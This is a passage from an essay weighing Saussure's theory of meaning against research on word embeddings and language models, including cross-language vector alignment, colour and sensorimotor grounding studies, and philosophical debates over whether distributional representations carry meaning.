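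The best-matched words, which include numbers and kinship terms, fit Saussure's idea of value better than "dog" does. "Thirty" means hardly anything apart from its place among the other numbers, and "aunt" means little apart from its place in a family. Yet these words vary least between languages. A word can get its meaning from its relations with other words without being peculiar to its language, as long as several languages have the same system. Even a peculiar system can have only a small effect. Danish *halvfjerds* (70) goes back to "three and a half times twenty", and irregular Danish numbers of this kind match other languages reliably less well than the regular ones, but only by about 0.02.

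Languages matched better if their speakers' societies were more alike on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. This still held after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and common ancestry, and the three factors together accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation. Words for food and drink followed cultural similarity most closely, with a correlation of 0.29. The team concludes that the results favour cultural influence over universal concepts, but doesn't rule out a set of universal elements from which languages build their words. Translation between editions of Wikipedia could produce some of the same pattern, if editors translate more often from languages close to their own. Vectors from film subtitles gave strongly correlated scores, but many subtitles are translations of dialogue from the same films.

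Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, dealt with differences of topic by using 38,500 English essays by learners with 35 native languages, who all answered prompts from the same list of 28. Essays by speakers of one language still resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. The average gap in cosine distance was 0.018, and it was smaller for high-scoring essays than for low-scoring ones. This fits the idea that a native language affects how people connect concepts, though people with the same native language often also come from the same country and have had similar schooling.

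In both the essays and Wikipedia, distances between words were more similar across languages within a group of related words, such as foods, than between groups, such as foods and religion. The difference in Wikipedia was modest: the correlation between two languages was on average 0.038 higher within groups. Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words match better than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no such relationship. Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger sample of 10,000 words and to comparing each word with the whole vocabulary instead of 100 neighbours.

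They suggest two sources for the differences between languages. Speakers may have different experiences of the world, or a historical accident may give one word unrelated meanings, which then draws other words closer together. *Mouton* is a mild example of the second kind. Because it means both sheep and mutton, it brings words about farming closer to words about cooking in French than in English, though nothing about sheep or French cooking makes this necessary.

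### Matching two models of one language

A mismatch between languages would mean little if two models of the same language didn't match either. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a program that translates vectors between models that embed whole passages of text. Like Conneau and colleagues, they used no matched pairs, training the program on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. It learns to produce vectors that a second program can't distinguish from the target model's own, to recover the original vector when it translates back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

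They then took new passages and checked whether each translated vector lay closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. Three of the five main models were derived from an earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so the informative pairs are those with different origins.

| Material (models of different origin) | Right passage closest |
|---|---|
| Same collection as the training passages | 82% to 100% |
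| Medical records | 1% to 60% |
| Text model to CLIP, which also learned from images | 0% to 35% |

Of these experiments, the one in the first row comes closest to what the difference claim describes. A passage's position relative to other passages is nearly always enough to identify it in another model. Some of the test conditions favoured a high score. Both halves of the training material came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, the models had learned from English text that probably overlapped, and the researchers kept the best of several training runs. The scores on medical records, whose vocabulary seldom occurs in the training passages, show how much the result depends on the kind of text. With only 10,000 passages from one of the models, the program got 1 per cent right in a test on one pair of models.

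*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares concepts across three language models. For "international agreements", the words that the concept's vector makes more likely include "mutual" and "jointly" in Qwen3, "common" and the German fragment "gemeins" in Llama 3.1, and "cooperation" in Gemma 2. The overlap between such word lists was small, though above chance for about three quarters of the concepts. The similarities between concepts carried over from model to model better than the words did. In Saussure's terms, the models are more alike in their values than in their signifiers.

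### Many languages in one model

A multilingual model could store "sheep" and *mouton* separately or as one concept with two names. According to *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), studies have repeatedly found that models have similar internal states for similar concepts in different languages, and partly separate a text's meaning from its language.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use these shared states, mainly on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on European languages. In their example, the model translates the Spanish *molino* ("mill") into English and the same concept from Polish into Russian, and they average its internal activity over both translations. They then insert this average while the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The model writes *moulin*,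 the French for "mill", although neither of the averaged translations involved French.

They did this for 256 pairs of nouns in 26 saved versions of the model. For most language pairs, the model expressed the inserted concept in the right language at least as often as when it simply translated the word. This was already true early in training, though languages with more training text fitted the shared space better.

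The differences Saussure described remain despite the shared space. French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife", and the model translated it as "woman" where the dictionary expected "wife". Körner and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that some apparent improvements after the insertion came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. Other languages distinguish the senses that French combines, so an average over those languages can help the model choose. This is close to the view that *louer* combines two shared concepts in one word.

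Grammar is partly shared too. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that the internal features marking a grammatical category, such as plural nouns or the past tense, overlap by up to 50 per cent between very different languages. So a Sanskrit plural could still differ considerably from a French one. In a small Llama model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that closely related languages tend to share more features, a pattern similar to the one across separate vocabularies.

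But a single model trained on many languages is weak evidence about the languages themselves. EuroLLM's training text included translations, which directly encourage a model to link *moulin* with "mill". It got better at translating from less common languages late in training, and Körner and colleagues suspect this was because its developers added translations between languages other than English at that stage. Limited capacity also favours reusing one concept for several languages. Conneau and colleagues trained vectors for each language separately, without either influence, so the match between them is stronger evidence about the vocabularies.

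### How much is particular to a language

No experiment gives a single percentage for how much the values of words differ between two languages, because grammar, topic and the limits of the methods also lower the scores. The cleanest figures are for English and Spanish, where the methods fail to match about one frequent word in five to its dictionary translation, and some of those failures are synonyms. For English and Chinese, they fail on more than half, even with a dictionary to start from. In Thompson and colleagues' scores, the part that differs between languages is small for numbers, perhaps a third for "dog", and most of the total for "feather".

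I think this evidence favours shared concepts over the strong form of Saussure's view, in which nothing is distinct before language, at least for widely written languages. It also favours Saussure over the view that a language is a list of names for ready-made concepts, because differences between vocabularies are common and partly predictable from culture. A Saussurean can reply that centuries of trade, translation and schooling have made these languages alike, so the concepts they seem to share are really borrowed values. This reply has some force because numbers match best, and counting in tens is a cultural invention. The reply is less convincing for "dog" and "wind", because speakers of different languages could have distinguished dogs and wind from their surroundings without contact with one another.

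## Colour words and the world outside text

A person who has never seen a colour can learn from other people that pink is closer to red than to green. Recent experiments show that people born blind know a good deal about which colours are alike and which objects have them, although many philosophers since Locke and Hume have doubted that they could understand colour coherently. Colour words are therefore a good test of the closure claim, that one can describe linguistic meaning without reference to the world.

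The claim raises three separate questions: whether text contains information about what its writers saw and did, whether vectors trained on that text preserve this information, and whether preserving it amounts to meaning. Experiments can answer the first two, but the third depends partly on what one takes meaning to be.

### Eighteen colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words with the colours themselves. They used an earlier experiment in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a space with axes for lightness, red to green and blue to yellow, where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They kept the 18 most common names and placed each at the average position of the chips people had given that name.

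They then took vectors for the same 18 words from models trained only on text. These included tables of PMI values, fastText (a relative of word2vec), and the language models BERT and ELECTRA, which received the words in sentences such as "the red skirt is there". For each set of vectors, they compared the table of similarities between words with the table of similarities between colours.

Their measure, Kendall's tau, depends on how often the two tables put a pair of similarities in the same order. If "red" is closer to "orange" than to "green" in both tables, that counts as an agreement. Tau is 1 if the tables always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

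| Vectors | Best result | Average over the model's layers |
|---|---|---|
| PMI tables (windows of 1, 2 and 3 words) | 0.14, 0.11, 0.17 | – |
| fastText | 0.23 | – |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 |

A tau of 0.24 means the two tables agree about 62 per cent of the time. The match is modest, but randomly reassigning the colours to the words never gave a significant one. Text therefore carries some trace of how colours look, and word vectors keep part of it. The match was also better in larger versions of BERT than in the smallest, where tau was 0.08.

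Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models capture the arrangement of colours markedly better than simple counts do, and the comparison with the PMI tables supports this. But fastText, which has a single vector per word, matches ELECTRA's best layer and beats BERT's average layer, so most of the information about colour similarity in these models was already available from neighbouring words.

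A second test gave much higher scores, but they are less informative than they look. The researchers averaged the vectors of the names people had used for each chip, weighting each name by how many people had used it. They then fitted a linear rule to predict the chip's colour from this average. For every set of vectors, the rule explained at least 70 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did when the chips' colours were shuffled.

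Suppose 30 people call a chip "blue" and 21 call it "green". A rule that maps the vectors for "blue" and "green" to an average blue and an average green will put the chip a little over halfway from green to blue, which is about right. Such a rule exists for almost any 18 vectors with hundreds of numbers each, including random ones. The test therefore mostly measures how well people's choice of names predicts a chip's colour. Shuffling the chips' colours can't reveal this problem, because it breaks the link between names and colours but leaves the word vectors unchanged.

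### Where the traces come from

Abdou and colleagues found no sign that colour words fit the colour space better if they occur more often in sentences such as "The banana is yellow", where one might expect a program to learn about colour. Words fitted better if they modified a wider range of nouns, and worse if they often occurred in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", where the colour word describes nothing visible.

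Warm colours such as red and yellow also fitted better than cool ones such as blue and green. Earlier research had found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, probably because the objects that matter to them tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this bias affects what people write. If so, the vectors reflect what people find worth mentioning as well as how colours look.

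If text left out something essential about colour, models that also learn from images should do better. In preliminary tests of two such models, the researchers found no major difference. This supports the closure claim only slightly, because both models were early and the test involved few words. The researchers also supplied the pairing of words with colours themselves, as Cowley and colleagues did with water and temperature, so the experiment doesn't show that a program could work out from text which colour is red.

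### Smell, touch and movement

Colour may be a favourable case, because people often write about it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of words and experiences, using existing ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales concern general properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six concern the senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five concern movements of body parts such as the hand or foot.

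In 2023, the researchers gave four language models practically the same instructions as the human raters. The models answered at first that they had no body, so the researchers asked to what extent "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

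| Model | Learned from | General properties (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from left to right is probably real. The researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare on the senses and movement than on the general properties, and the smaller sample should have made any shortfall in the models harder to detect on those scales.

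Xu and colleagues also compared how words are arranged relative to one another, since "pasta" and "roses" can have similar ratings for smell although "pasta" is far more like "noodles". For the two GPT models, agreement with people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the general properties, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement. The gap is a matter of degree, since GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things with the hand or arm still correlated at 0.66 with the human average, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

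They offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may seldom describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. If the first is right, more or better text could improve the results. Only the second would count directly against the closure claim, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

Images seem to help, though the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people's ratings link to vision, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26 per cent. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and the companies have not published the details. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes it less likely that images explain GPT-4's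 lead.

The gap persists in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people listed the properties of abstract concepts. It reports a large and consistent difference in how much people and models draw on bodily and emotional experience. It also reports internal features related to such experience in two Gemma 3 models. So a model may store information about experience that its answers don't reflect in the way people's answers do.

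### What simple word vectors keep

Xu and colleagues asked models for ratings but did not examine the models' vectors. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) tried to recover the 11 ratings for the senses and movement from word vectors. They used 34,110 words and phrases, fitted their programs to 70 per cent of them and held back 15 per cent for the final test. The simplest method gave a new word the weighted average of the ratings of its five nearest neighbours.

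Predicting a word's ratings from those of its neighbours in word2vec's vectors gave an average squared error of 0.015, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. This was nearly half the error of 0.028 from giving every word the average rating. A small neural network gave similar results with GloVe's and BERT's vectors. Words used in similar contexts therefore tend to involve the senses and the body in similar ways.

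Gupta and colleagues found the lowest errors for taste and smell and conclude that text captures these senses well, but the errors alone don't show this. Most words have little to do with taste or smell, so a program can guess close to zero for nearly all of them and seldom be far wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues because Gupta and colleagues trained their program on thousands of human ratings. The vectors show which words are alike, and the ratings specify how they are alike. Spelling classifiers worked similarly, since a person had to identify the letters first.

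*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) applies the same kind of test to Chinese. It notes that large language models may have learned from images as well as text, or encountered the test material in training, which is a good reason to prefer simple word vectors for this purpose.

### Why text carries traces of the world

*Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* (Gastaldi, 2021) rejects the usual explanation for such results, which is that people use similar words in similar situations, so neighbouring words stand in for the situations. Gastaldi argues that programs such as word2vec only compare words with other words, and nothing in their calculations corresponds to a situation or to a speaker's mind. In Gastaldi's view, language is more like chess, where the rules fix which moves count, than like a hammer, which people use as they please.

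Gastaldi's own explanation comes from Saussure's idea that thought and sound divide each other. Someone who doesn't know English may hear "plead" and "bleed" as the same word, then eventually notice that one goes with speeches in court and the other with red liquid, and so learn to tell *p* from *b*. Conversely, someone who knows the words "river" and "stream" may start to distinguish two kinds of water that they had seen as one. Because thought and sound shape each other, the pattern of forms in a text keeps traces of the distinctions speakers make in what they talk about.

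This explains why analysing forms should reveal anything about meaning, which Harris left unexplained when he denied that the structures of language and meaning coincide. It also suggests why movement leaves a weaker trace than pleasantness. A distinction that speakers seldom put into words would leave hardly any trace, however well they know it from experience.

But the explanation undermines the strong version of the closure claim, because the listener needs the courtroom and the blood to tell the two words apart, and a program given only text has neither. The program benefits from distinctions that people with access to both have already made. Gastaldi concedes in a footnote that a theory of meaning can hardly avoid the question of perception, whose role "is still far from being clear".

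Gastaldi also seems too quick to dismiss situations outside the text. In Abdou and colleagues' results, colour words that modify many different nouns fit the colour space best. People choose which nouns to call red largely by looking at things, so the neighbours of "red" reflect such situations. Similarly, a linear rule can recover cities' coordinates from their vectors, and that information comes from where the cities are.

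### Which structuralist assumptions embeddings share

In *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, Arseniev-Koehler (2021) asks whether sociologists who use word vectors thereby accept a structuralist theory of meaning. Arseniev-Koehler identifies three core structuralist assumptions: that meaning is relational, that a coherent system underlies varied usage, and that linguists can study the system as if it were static. Simple word vectors rest on all three, but other models depart from them.

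| Assumption | How simple word vectors share it | How other models depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A vector means nothing outside its own space | Some also learn from images or sounds |
| Coherent | "Depression" has one vector for economics and mental health | Language models compute a new vector for each use |
| Static | Researchers analyse a finished set of vectors | Neural networks adjust their vectors with each new text |

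The departure from coherence is large. In a study Arseniev-Koehler cites, a single vector per word explained, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variation among a word's vectors in different contexts. Yet on many tasks, models that compute a vector for each use of a word do only slightly better than models with one vector per word, so a good deal of word meaning may be stable across contexts.

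The relational assumption matters most for the closure claim. Arseniev-Koehler's example is "recession". People can learn from text that it goes with "money" and "finance", but they can also recognise a recession on a chart of share prices. But most people have never experienced royalty and still use the word correctly. In one experiment, the nearest neighbours of "apple" in word2vec were "apples", "pear", "fruit" and "berry". When the program also learned from sounds, the nearest neighbours were "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew". Sound adds something that text leaves out, but it isn't obvious that this is part of the meaning of "apple", since most speakers would say that an apple is more like a pear than like chips.

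Arseniev-Koehler also points out that using word vectors doesn't commit researchers to the closure claim. They may assume only that distribution correlates with meaning, as Harris did. The stronger claim that distribution *is* meaning needs a separate argument.

### Whether keeping the traces is meaning

Sahlgren concludes that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning. This assumes that meaning consists of differences within a language and that distribution records all those differences. The evidence on movement casts some doubt on the second assumption, at least for the texts and models researchers have tried, but most critics reject the first.

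Stine and Deitrick (2025) adopt the first premise as a definition in *The Differential Meaning of Models*. They assume that in a computer model, the meaning of a set of symbols is the shape formed by the distances between them, but add that this shape depends on how one measures distance. They compare a set of vectors to exposed film and the choice of measure to developing it, since the same film can produce different pictures. If they are right, the vectors alone don't determine even purely relational meaning. This fits the finding that the cosines between word2vec's vectors depend partly on how training happened to stretch them.

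An older objection holds that relations between symbols can never be enough to give them meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system of ungrounded symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. He argued that the symbols in a book have meaning only because its readers supply it. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) accept that a machine must connect its symbols to the world, but they deny that this rules out machine understanding in general. In their view, understanding depends on how a system is embedded in the world, and a program with its own experience and goals could in principle have the right connections.

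Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which typically concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it doesn't know what to suggest, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

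The bear example is the weaker part of the argument. Today's language models give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written far more about bears than two islanders would. (Most models also learn from images or human feedback, so they don't learn from form alone.) The argument's definition of meaning is harder to answer. If meaning is a relation between form and something else, a program that has only the form lacks one side of the relation, however much the form reveals about the other. But this conclusion, like Sahlgren's, follows from the definition of meaning it starts with.

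Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject Bender and Koller's definition in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that meaning arises largely from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts in the same mind or model. Words such as "unicorn" support this view, because they have a meaning but refer to nothing. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, researchers can learn what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, much as Abdou and colleagues did with colours. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models capture important aspects of meaning, which allows for gaps like the one for movement.

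Conceptual role faces the same problem with colour that the difference claim faced with the months, because swapping red and green in an idealised colour space would leave every distance unchanged. A defender can reply that "red" is also linked to "blood" and "green" to "grass". Conneau and colleagues succeeded in pairing English words with Spanish ones, which suggests that a whole vocabulary may fit the world in only one way. Even so, matching words to the world this way would require access to both.

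Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) comes closest to Saussure. Weatherby argues that language is first a cultural and poetic system and only later a means of referring to things, and that language models capture this system. If so, a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it has language. This reasonably explains how a model can write a convincing sonnet about a colour it has never seen. It explains "red" itself less well, because texts reflect the similarity of red and orange only if some of their writers could see it or had learned it from people who could.

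Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) draws on philosophers such as Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When Putnam said "elm", the word still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have the same kind of history of use in a community, which may be enough for the model's words to refer too. One can object that a speaker joins such a community partly by intending to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model has any such intention.

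If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Bender and Koller are wrong to conclude that a model trained on form alone is cut off from reference. But this wouldn't support the closure claim. "Elm" and "beech" could have almost identical vectors, as they may have had almost identical descriptions in Putnam's mind, and still refer to different trees. The difference in what they refer to would depend on the trees and on the people who can tell them apart.
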